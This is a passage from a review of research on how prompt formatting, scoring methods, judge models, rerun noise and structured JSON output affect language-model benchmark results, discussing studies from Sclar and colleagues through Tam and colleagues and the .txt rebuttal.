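| two line breaks | 0.0 | 28.0 | 31.1 |
| line break, four spaces | 25.6 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
| line break, tab | 34.1 | 25.6 | 33.5 |

The token model went from solving a third of the problems to solving almost none. The byte model stayed between 25.6% and 28.0% over all nine versions, a difference of four problems out of 164. The token model's score probably fell because Python functions continue on an indented line, and the tokenizer often merges the line break and the indentation into one token. A prompt that stops at the line break splits this token. Consistent with this explanation, the token model did much better with the endings that add spaces or a tab after the break.

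Zheng and colleagues also tried broader edits that keep a problem's meaning, and counted a problem as solved only if the model solved all five variants. Averaged over four kinds of edit, the token model's score fell from 32.9% to 14.9% and the byte model's from 26.2% to 18.7%. The gap between the models was widest for edits to spacing and indentation.

The collapse isn't good evidence for shared computation, because the byte model also processes form and content in one network and hardly reacted. The token model fails because it almost never saw such input in training. The problem mainly affects models that directly continue a text. Chat software puts fixed markers between the user's message and the reply, so a trailing space in the message doesn't come directly before the first word of the answer.

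### The original tasks with newer models

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, came closest to repeating the experiment of Sclar and colleagues. They used 52 tasks from the same collection and nearly the same grammar of formats, with two solved examples per prompt, ten formats and 1,000 items per task. They dropped task190, one of the tasks where a single edit had a large effect in the original study, because some of its labels were wrong. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

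They scored every model in two ways, by probability ranking and by the written answer, which had to match the reference exactly. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, in points, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Probability ranking | Written answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 6 |
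| Qwen2.5 3B | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 | 16 |

Under probability ranking, the largest model in each family has the scores that vary least. For Gemma 2 9B, noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points, which is as large as the one in the table.

When models write out their answers, the larger ones are no longer steadier. Gemma 2 9B goes from the steadiest model to the least steady. Because answers had to match exactly, this column counts changes in wording as well as changes in answer.

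The researchers also compared ways to reduce the spread. Batch calibration tests the idea that a format adds a constant bias toward some option. It averages each option's log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts this average from the option's log-probability on each question. Suppose "yes" averages −0.3 and "no" averages −1.5. If their values on one question are −0.6 and −0.9, the model would answer "yes". But "yes" is 0.3 below its average and "no" is 0.6 above, so the calibrated answer is "no".

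Calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight, so at least part of the spread came from a constant bias. The method assumes that the right answers are divided fairly evenly among the options. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the items, calibration removed a justified preference for that answer as if it were bias, and performance fell more than with any other method.

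Template ensembling runs each question in five formats and averages the probabilities, which takes five times as much compute. It significantly reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format can distort the average.

The researchers fine-tuned models on examples from the same tasks, each written in several formats. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose a lot, but surprisingly, the spread fell significantly on only one of the eight models. It rose on another and showed no significant change on the other six. Adding a penalty for giving different answers in different formats made both accuracy and spread worse than fine-tuning without it.

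On ten of the tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean spread (points) | Mean spread with voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The prompt for the two large models included an instruction, in capitals, to output only the answer, which suits exact-match scoring. If the small models didn't get the same instruction, it may account for some of the difference between the large and small models.

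GPT-4.1's mean spread was 3.2 points, which may be just noise. By the estimate in the previous section, ten equally good formats would have an expected spread of about 3.4 points, assuming the usual 1,000 items. On some tasks, however, the two large models had spreads of 8 to 10 points, which is too much for chance. Voting, which takes the most common answer over several formats, reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases and left accuracy almost unchanged.

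### Training a model to ignore the form of the prompt

Developers can also train a model from the start on several versions of each prompt. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) compared ways of doing this. The templates are human-written and differ in wording as well as structure, so the results don't isolate the effect of layout. Sadrieh trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction tuning, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. Two of the models were small (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B), and the other two had 8 billion parameters.

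Sadrieh first tested whether some templates are simply worse than others, in which case the same template should be the worst on every question. The test compared the spread between the templates' average scores with the average spread on single questions. Changes in opposite directions on different questions cancel out in the average scores. Reporting only the best and worst templates' average scores would therefore have missed, on average, 54% of the variation on single questions.

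The proposed remedy changes how the model learns from the templates. In training, each example yields a gradient, a list of small adjustments that would reduce the model's error, one for each parameter. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each template in the 1-billion Llama and found that, for 57% of the parameters, at least two templates called for adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these, and about a fifth of the adjustment cancels out. Gradient merging works differently:

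1. For each template, drop the smallest 20% of the adjustments.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the adjustments that have the same sign as the total.

A second version drops adjustments at random instead of by size.

On the two small models, merging roughly halved the variance of a question's score across templates, counting only questions that the model could answer with at least one template. Sometimes the variance fell because the model became consistently wrong. Merging barely changed the gap between the best and worst templates. On the 8-billion-parameter models, merging lost its advantage. Sadrieh trained those models with LoRA and suspects that LoRA's added parameters don't merge well.

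Mixing all the templates at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but didn't reliably make individual answers more stable. Two methods that explicitly reward consistency did no better overall. One of them trains the model to give the same output probabilities for every version of a prompt, which worked in the Llama models on familiar tasks but not on new ones. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst template still ranged from 34% of the average score on the larger Llama to 57% on the smaller one.

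### Size, instruction tuning and recency

Larger models are usually, but not always, steadier. The clearest evidence is the ranking column for the eight open models, where the larger models in each family were steadier. Sadrieh found less variance on single questions in both models with 8 billion parameters than in the small ones. The gap between the best and worst templates shrank with size for Llama but grew for Qwen, perhaps because part of the larger Qwen model was left out of the training. In the separator experiment, the 70-billion Llama had a slightly smaller spread than the 8-billion Llama on MMLU but a much larger spread on CommonsenseQA. Comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or between small open models and GPT-4.1, can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also had newer data and different training.

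Instruction tuning doesn't remove the effect. Sclar and colleagues still found substantial spreads between formats in tuned models, as did the separator study. The content of the tuning data probably matters more than whether a model was tuned at all. The 3-billion-parameter Llama that barely reacted to separators is the most encouraging case, but without its scores from before tuning, we can't tell whether tuning was the reason. Training on more templates made Sadrieh's small models steadier, though each additional template helped less.

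Newer small models are less sensitive to prompt format than older ones when scored by probability ranking, but not clearly so when scored on written answers. With probability ranking, Sclar and colleagues found a median standard deviation of about 4 points for LLaMA-2-7B, while models of similar size from 2024 averaged between 1.5 and 3. With written answers, the older models had median spreads of 12 to 28 points over ten formats, and the newer Llama and Qwen models averaged 16 and 19.

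Among large closed models, the typical spread was already close to chance level for GPT-3.5 and still is for GPT-4.1, but the largest spreads have shrunk. A quarter of GPT-3.5's tasks had spreads of 14.8 points or more, while the largest for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were around 10 points. Part of that difference is because GPT-3.5 was tested on 320 formats and the newer models on ten.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 0324, both from spring 2025, are the newest large models in these experiments. Neither writes a thinking trace before its answer, so the results may not apply to later models that do.

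## Whether the answer changes or only the score

The spreads reported so far are in recorded accuracy, which depends on the scoring method as well as the model's answers. When only the scoring method changed, Gemma 2 9B went from the steadiest of eight small models to the least steady. Hua and colleagues argue that scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts, and they checked this by comparing the usual scoring methods with a judge.

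### Rescoring with a judge

They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers scored the open models both by probability ranking and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge their written answers against the reference.

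On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by probability ranking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The standard deviation fell similarly for the older Llama 2 7B chat model, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so this stability isn't limited to newer models.

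The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates. For every pair of templates, the researchers computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both and −1 if the order is reversed. On ARC-Challenge, the judge raised the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.92 could mean that six in ten pairs of templates agreed completely and the rest differed by one such swap. Llama 3.1 and Ministral averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, so they could easily change places by chance. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the average only from 0.15 to 0.50.

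The templates probably explain why ranking did so badly. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates require the response to begin with words such as "The answer is" or "I have chosen option" instead of an option's label. A model that follows such a template puts nearly all its probability on "The" or "I", and ranking then compares the small probabilities left for the options. Gemma's lowest accuracy, 25%, is what guessing would give.

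Good fixed rules can do as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers' extraction rules used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equal. The average rank correlation was 0.96 both with the rules and with the judge.

A judge can also add variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them. The problem may be worse without a reference answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose the better of two responses under two equivalent instructions. GPT-4o mini chose the same response under both instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on seven, though ten questions are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

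### Responses without a readable answer

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much of the variation comes from responses that the scorer can't read. The experiment collected 140,000 responses from four models on seven question sets. Each model answered 200 questions per set, five times under each of five wrappers. A wrapper is the text around the question, including the instruction on how to answer. The five wrappers asked for the bare answer, a JSON object, lines of keys and values, the same lines between fixed markers, or reasoning followed by an answer line.

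The Format Sensitivity Index is calculated like the spread, but across wrappers that also change the output format. A companion index does the same for parseability, the share of responses from which the extraction rules obtain an answer. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the seven question sets:

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of parseability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
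| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |

The models with the largest swings in accuracy also had the largest swings in parseability. Under the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with the marks that open a Markdown code block, although the prompt had ruled out Markdown. The rules could parse only 2.8% of its responses, and its accuracy was 0.7%. A program that skipped the opening marks might have recovered many of the answers, so its accuracy here is weak evidence of what Phi-4 knew. Qwen had the smallest swing in accuracy, 2.4 points, which chance alone could produce with 200 questions per set.

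Mehta also fitted a regression that allows for average differences between models, question sets and wrappers. A 10-point fall in parseability went with an 8.2-point fall in accuracy. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because an unreadable response counts as wrong. If a model is right on 82% of questions whatever the wrapper, making a random 10% of its responses unreadable lowers its accuracy by 8.2 points. The result fits the idea that the wrappers mainly affected readability, but it can't show what the answers would have been if the unreadable responses had been readable.

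The length limit makes these figures harder to interpret. Mehta allowed at most 24 tokens per response, or about 18 English words, even with the wrapper that asked for reasoning first. A model that reasoned at normal length would reach the limit before writing its answer line, so no scoring method could recover its answer.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar limit in a test of six prompts on six models, which repeated another team's experiment on mathematics problems. The original prompt asked for only the final answer, "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`", and the models had 50 tokens to respond. On 10,000 problems, Qwen3-8B copied the word "ANSWER" into the box in 43.8% of its responses. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-32B began to reason and ran out of tokens, so more than 98% of their responses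 contained no box.

The researchers then put one solved example, "What is 1+1?" with 2 in the box, before the problem. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B, from 0.1% to 22.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.5% to 34.8% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B still left out the box 38.6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, which had rarely failed on format, stayed at about 19%.

These failures had misled the original team. They had trained a small network, called a router, to choose which layers of a language model to skip or repeat for each problem, and reported that it raised accuracy. When Westerhoff and colleagues reran the original setup, the router helped only on models whose answers the prompt had garbled. Once the prompt included the solved example, the router's first choice no longer raised accuracy on any model. Its earlier gains had come from repairing the format of the answers rather than improving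 the mathematics.

Newer and larger models still have such problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning contest, compares answers with the reference by position, so one missing line can make later correct answers count as wrong. Custom parsing raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Failure rates can also vary widely within a model family and between benchmarks. In the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, extraction failed on 94.1% of MMLU responses from the smallest EuroLLM model and on 1.2% from the next size up. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, the rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge and 21.2% on GPQA.

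Some of these errors go beyond scoring. Phi-4's JSON may have contained correct answers that a judge would have found. But a judge would also mark a box wrong if it held the word "ANSWER" instead of an answer, and in that case the prompt did change what the model wrote. Neither case is evidence that the format interfered with the model's work on the problem.

### What the objection doesn't cover

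Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates are mostly paraphrases, and no two differ only in a separator, spacing or casing. The MATH templates come closer to changing only the formatting, since they mainly vary headings such as "Problem" and "Task", but their solved examples also change.

Changes in layout can affect results even when small changes in wording have little effect. Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes in wording, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed their ranking of 11 models. Replacing the labels A to D with $, &, # and @ reversed the order of about three in ten pairs of models. They scored these tests by ranking the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options, so a judge reading the models' written answers might have found a smaller effect.

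Parsing failures also can't explain the spreads that Sclar and colleagues found under probability ranking, because ranking always returns a valid option. Ranking can still misrepresent what a model would write, as it did for Gemma 2. That problem should be smaller in few-shot prompts, because every solved example has an option in the answer slot and the prompt ends where the next answer belongs.

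*Look at the Text* offers some support for this. It compared ranking with written answers when the questions contained typos, scrambled words or reordered options. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma chat models, the two methods disagreed on more than half of the questions, and the written answers were much steadier than the ranked ones. For Mistral 7B, the methods disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, and the written answers varied about as much as the ranked ones. Across four versions of each question with different typos, Mistral's written answers varied about as much as they would if one of the four answers differed from the rest on 40% of questions. This result concerns typos rather than layout, but it shows that a model can remain sensitive to such changes even when its ranked and written answers largely agree.

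The human ratings that Hua and colleagues collected also show that some answers changed. Three students checked one model's responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA.

The researchers read these figures as evidence of stability. The figures also show that at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, on 27% of all the questions and nearly half of the GPQA questions. These percentages exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so the share of questions with any change of answer may be higher.

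A single deviation in twelve puts a question among the 27%, so two templates picked at random will differ much less often. That rate can be estimated from the reported Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If a share p of all the answers is right, two answers picked at random disagree in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). On ARC-Challenge, kappa was 0.77 and Gemma was right about 90% of the time, so two templates differed on roughly (1 − 0.77) × 0.18, or 4%, of the questions. On GPQA, where kappa was 0.67, they differed on at most 16%.

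### Equal accuracy with different answers

Half a point of variation in accuracy is compatible with 4% of answers flipping, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Take 100 questions in two formats:

| | Right in format 2 | Wrong in format 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in format 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong in format 1 | 10 | 20 |

If a change of format makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, a model that scored 70% still scores 70%, even though 20 of its answers have flipped. The change in accuracy is the difference between the rates of these two kinds of flip, and the flip rate is their sum.

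Gemma's results on ARC-Challenge fit this pattern. If two templates differ on 4% of nearly 1,200 questions, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the accuracies should have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The templates were about equally good, as Hua and colleagues conclude, but the answers to some questions still depended on the template.

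Stable accuracy is enough for ranking models on a leaderboard. But a person who asks a single question cares whether a different format would change the answer. So does a researcher testing the shared-computation hypothesis, because a format could disrupt how a model processes many questions without changing its average accuracy.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measures the stability of answers directly. For each question, it finds the most common answer across the versions of the prompt and computes the share of versions that produced it. If 9 of 12 versions produce C and 3 produce A, the consistency is 0.75. The measure doesn't need a reference answer, and it detects changes from one wrong answer to another.

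### Why the identical prompt needs a rerun

A count of flipped answers means little unless it is compared with the count from rerunning the same prompt. In the example, 20 of the 100 answers flipped when the format changed. If rerunning format 1 with exactly the same prompt flips 18 answers, the change of format explains few, if any, of those 20. If the rerun flips none, the change of format explains all of them.

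Reruns of the same prompt differ mainly because the software usually samples tokens at random. In Mehta's data, five responses to an identical prompt contained more than one distinct answer in 42.3% of cases. Even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), a model hosted on a company's servers may produce different outputs for the same prompt.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 as a judge at temperature zero to compare two models' responses to the same 500 prompts. Each comparison ended in a win for one model or a tie. In three identical runs, the overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the outcomes differed between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

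To test a change in the judge's instructions, Yorke ran both setups at least twice. The baseline is the average of their two rerun rates, and the excess is how far the rate of changes between the setups exceeds it. A little algebra shows why both rerun rates belong in the baseline. Let a model answer a question correctly with probability p in one format and q in another:

- Two runs in the first format disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).
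- Two runs in the second disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).
- One run in each format disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in one format and q in another. The disagreement rate between the formats exceeds the average disagreement rate between reruns of the same format by (p − q)². This excess is zero only if the format doesn't change the chance of a right answer. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the formats disagree 42% of the time and reruns disagree 33% of the time on average, so the excess is 9 points.

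These are three of the comparisons that Yorke made with the original instructions:

| Change to the instructions | Outcomes changed (%) | Average of the two rerun rates (%) | Excess (points) | Change in overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add a description of the task | 23.3 | 19.5 | 3.8 | +0.5 |
| put accuracy first | 26.9 | 20.3 | 6.7 | −0.5 |
| give only a verdict, no reasoning | 41.6 | 13.4 | 28.2 | −4.1 |

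Putting accuracy first barely affected the overall score, but it changed 26.9% of outcomes. Reruns alone would account for only about three quarters of those changes. Asking for just a verdict had a much larger effect, mostly by turning wins into ties, though that setup also dropped several other instructions. Its outcomes were also far more repeatable, with 5.6% changing on a rerun, so the noise measured in one format can't be used to estimate the noise in another.

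The baseline also differs between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.37% of 4,116 results flipped between two runs, including 32 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and none from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the flips came from a change in one model's token limit between the runs.

Some prompt changes clearly affect a model's answers more than rerunning the same prompt does. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model sorted research questions by what had become of them. Its answers agreed across identical reruns with a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95, but answers to an equivalent rewrite of the prompt agreed with those to the original at only 0.68. Replacing the category names with codes such as L1 and L2, while keeping the definitions word for word, lowered agreement to 0.57.

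Counting flips can also hide an effect. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a panel of models flagged software tests that demanded more than the task description did. An identical rerun changed 6 of 138 flags, and adding the reference solution to the prompt changed 5. The rerun added some flags and removed others, but the reference solution only added them. Five changes would all go in the same direction by chance only about one time in 16, so the direction of the flips is worth comparing as well as their number.

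Hua and colleagues generated all their responses with greedy decoding but don't report a rerun. Some of the changes in GPT-4.1 mini's answers to MATH, SimpleQA and a third benchmark may therefore come from differences between runs rather than from the templates. This is less of a concern for Gemma, because its weights are public and researchers can run it under controlled conditions.

When a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every flip comes from the edit to the prompt, but any other small edit might have flipped just as many answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in medical questions altered 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence altered 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. They recommend comparing the edit of interest with a harmless one that changes a similar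 number of tokens. A new separator, for example, could be compared with a slight rewording of the instruction. If both edits flip the same number of answers, the model is sensitive to small changes in general, not to layout in particular.

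## The first comparisons of free and structured answers, and the dispute over them

Most of the experiments so far changed the layout of the question, but *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) changed the form of the answer. It reported that models reason worse when they have to respond in JSON, XML or YAML. A company that sells software for structured output published a rebuttal in November 2024, and others soon reran parts of both.

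### Three ways to get JSON from a model

Tam and colleagues compared answers in ordinary text with three ways of getting structured output. The strictest was the providers' JSON mode, which the researchers assumed used constrained decoding. The second was a prompt instruction that showed the schema, which the model could ignore. The third was two-pass answering, in which the model answered in ordinary text and then converted that answer to the required format.

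The schema had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Three tasks called for reasoning:

- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.
- Last Letter Concatenation, in which "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" should give NRDN.
- Shuffled Objects, in which people swap things several times and the model has to work out who ends up with what.

Four more were classification tasks, including task280 from Sclar and colleagues' experiments and DDXPlus, where the model uses a patient's profile to pick one of 49 diseases. Each result averages nine prompts, which combined three task descriptions with three wordings of the format.

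These are the accuracies, in percent, for the three models that the researchers tested in all three columns:

| Task | Model | Text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
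| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Two-pass answering scored about the same as text for most models. Llama 3 lost a little because it sometimes made mistakes in the conversion.

Tam and colleagues conclude that format restrictions hurt reasoning, that stricter restrictions generally hurt more, and that JSON mode can help with classification. The table only partly fits the second claim. Llama 3 scored higher on GSM8K in JSON mode than with the looser instruction. With that instruction, Gemini's GSM8K score did not drop, and its Last Letter score rose by 12 points.

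Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. GPT-3.5 averaged 25.2% on Last Letter, with a standard deviation of 29 points across the nine prompts. With a spread that large, at least one prompt must have given more than 50% and another about 15% or less, although all nine asked for the same thing.

The gains on classification are largest on DDXPlus. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrows the possible answers, while free text leads to distractions and parsing errors. The first explanation is doubtful, since a plain JSON mode only checks the syntax and would accept any disease in the answer field. If the second is right, some of the gain comes from how the answers were scored. Results on the other classification tasks were mixed. In JSON mode, Llama 3 gained 9 points on task280 and lost 5 on MultiFin, which sorts financial texts by topic.

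### The check on parsing errors

The researchers considered whether the losses came from answers that their program couldn't read. They used Claude 3 Haiku, which they call a "perfect text parser", to find the final answer in text responses, and counted how often parsing failed for structured ones. GPT-3.5 and Gemini had almost no parsing failures with JSON on the reasoning tasks. Parsing failed for only 0.15% of Llama 3's answers to the Last Letter questions, yet its accuracy there fell by 42 points. The researchers concluded that parsing errors are not the main cause.

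That holds for those cases but not for every model. Claude 3 Haiku lost the most on GSM8K, falling from 86.5% in text to 23.4% with the JSON instruction, and 60% of its JSON responses could not be parsed. If Claude would otherwise have solved 86.5% of those questions, parsing failures account for 52 of the 63 points it lost. By the same estimate, they account for 17 of the 26 points that Llama 3 lost on GSM8K. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema, Claude scored 87.0%, GPT-3.5 came within two points of its text score, and Llama 3 lost ten points.

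The lenient parser also raised the baseline score. The researchers rescored one set of GSM8K text answers with a fixed rule that looked for "The final answer is" followed directly by a number, which rejects an answer such as "$460". GPT-3.5 scored 75.5% with the language model as parser but only 43.7% under the fixed rule, which is below the 49.3% it averaged with JSON. The language model gives the better estimate of what GPT-3.5 got right, but the comparison favored text as long as unreadable JSON counted as wrong. Tam and colleagues found that scores rose when Claude repaired the broken responses.

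### When the answer comes before the reasoning

The near-zero scores in JSON mode have a simpler cause, which is the order of the fields. On Last Letter, all of GPT-3.5's JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model gave its four letters before writing any reasoning that could have helped. Tam and colleagues noticed this and say that it turned the test into one of answering directly.

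How much this costs is easy to measure, because a developer can swap the two fields and leave everything else alone. Singh, in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, did so for GPT-4o mini in JSON mode. The table shows accuracy in percent with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Task | Reasoning first | Answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 94.2 | 31.8 |
| Last Letter | 90.0 | 2.7 |
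| Shuffled Objects | 79.7 | 14.2 |

The larger GPT-4o's score fell from 95.8% to 53.8% on GSM8K. *Structured outputs* (Castillo, 2024) reports a smaller drop for GPT-4o on a harder set of reasoning questions, from 46.7% to 33.3%. All these responses were JSON, so braces and quotation marks did not cause the loss.

GPT-4o mini's 2.7% on Last Letter is close to the 1.8% and 0.7% that Tam and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 and Gemini in JSON mode. For Gemini, there is direct evidence that the field order caused the low score. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, generated 100 random schemas and found that Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically every time, which puts "answer" before "reasoning". He renamed the answer field "solution" so it would come second, and also improved the prompts. With the schema enforced, Gemini 1.5 Flash then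 scored 81.3% on Last Letter and 93.0% on GSM8K, compared with 82.7% and 93.7% in text. The gaps in the original study were 65 and 42 points.

Field order probably accounts for nearly all of Gemini's loss in JSON mode, and for most of GPT-3.5's on Last Letter. It doesn't explain the losses from the format instruction, because those prompts showed the reasoning field first. The effect of field order fits the explanation that a format can leave a model less room to reason, but it is little evidence on whether form and content share a computation.

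It also undermines the claim that stricter formats do more damage. When Tam and colleagues later added GPT-4o mini, they tested OpenAI's newer feature, which enforces a whole schema and was the strictest setting in the study. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, the feature also keeps the schema's fields in order. It scored higher than both JSON mode and the instruction on all three reasoning tasks, and higher than text on Last Letter, 86.1% to 83.1%.

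The alphabetical sorting has mostly ended. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced that the API keeps fields in the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 models, so a developer who puts the answer field first will still get the answer first.

### The rebuttal from .txt

The rebuttal came from a company called .txt. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argues that structured generation, the company's term for constrained decoding, improves performance instead of harming it. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells servers and libraries that hold models to a schema, according to AI Engineer's *txt (Outlines)*, and has raised money to develop the approach, according to its own *txt raises $11.9M to make AI speak computer*. Kurt ran the tests with Outlines, the company's own library, but published the code so that others could repeat them.

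Kurt's main complaint is that the prompts were unequal. Tam and colleagues had released the records of their experiments, and he looked up a prompt behind Llama 3's poor result on Last Letter in JSON mode. It described the task and added only "You must use the tool". It didn't name a tool, mention JSON or show the schema. The text prompts specified how the answer should look. Any difference in results could come from the missing instructions as well as from the decoder.

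Kurt also objects to the parser. He scored Llama 3's recorded text answers for one Last Letter prompt in three ways. A strict rule gave 35%, the Claude-based parser gave 57%, and a set of looser rules that he wrote after reading the failures gave 61%. The looser rules accept answers such as "e-S-S-E". The parser did make errors, but they don't support his rebuttal, because they lowered the score for text and so can't have created its advantage over JSON.

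For the reruns, Kurt first repeated the text condition with nearly the same prompt. He only corrected its solved example, which had two names although the questions have four. Llama 3 scored 66% when it wrote freely and 68% when the decoder held it to the same wording. He then wrote a new prompt that described the JSON schema and showed an example of it. With this kind of prompt, his results on the three tasks were:

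| Task | Decoder off (%) | Decoder on (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Last Letter | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | 40.7 | 44.4 |

These differences are small, and the four points on Last Letter amount to only six questions out of 150. The results support the claim that constrained decoding didn't hurt Llama 3's performance here, but they are only weak evidence that it helps.

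A bigger problem with the comparison is that, in at least two of the three tasks, the "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON and showed examples in JSON. In those tasks, Kurt was comparing JSON that was only requested in the prompt with JSON that the decoder enforced. Tam and colleagues had asked whether models answer worse in JSON than in prose. If asking for JSON makes answers worse, it would do so equally in both of Kurt's conditions, and the comparison would not show it.

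### Castillo's reruns

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and specified a text format for the unstructured condition, with free reasoning followed by a line for the answer. He used three solved examples per prompt. .txt was still right about Llama 3, which did about as well with enforced JSON as with text: 79.5% versus 80.0% on GSM8K, 78.0% versus 74.0% on Last Letter, and 43.9% versus 42.7% on Shuffled Objects.

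The result did not carry over to GPT-4o mini. On GSM8K and Last Letter, text and JSON were close, and neither was consistently better. On Shuffled Objects, text won clearly. The table adds his later results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same task, in percent:

| Model | Examples | Text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | none | 95.1 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | three | 92.7 | 62.6 | 65.9 |
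| Gemini 1.5 Flash | none | 97.2 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | three | 92.7 | 98.4 | 85.0 |

The reasoning field came first in all of these, so field order can't be the cause. Parsing errors can't be the cause either, because GPT-4o mini had none on this task with JSON mode or the enforced schema.

But the size of the loss depends heavily on the prompt. With an enforced schema, GPT-4o mini lost 5 points when the prompt had no examples and 27 when it had three. Castillo tried improving the prompts but couldn't close the gap. The model may have tracked the swaps less carefully in JSON because it wrote less, but he doesn't report how long the reasoning was in each format.

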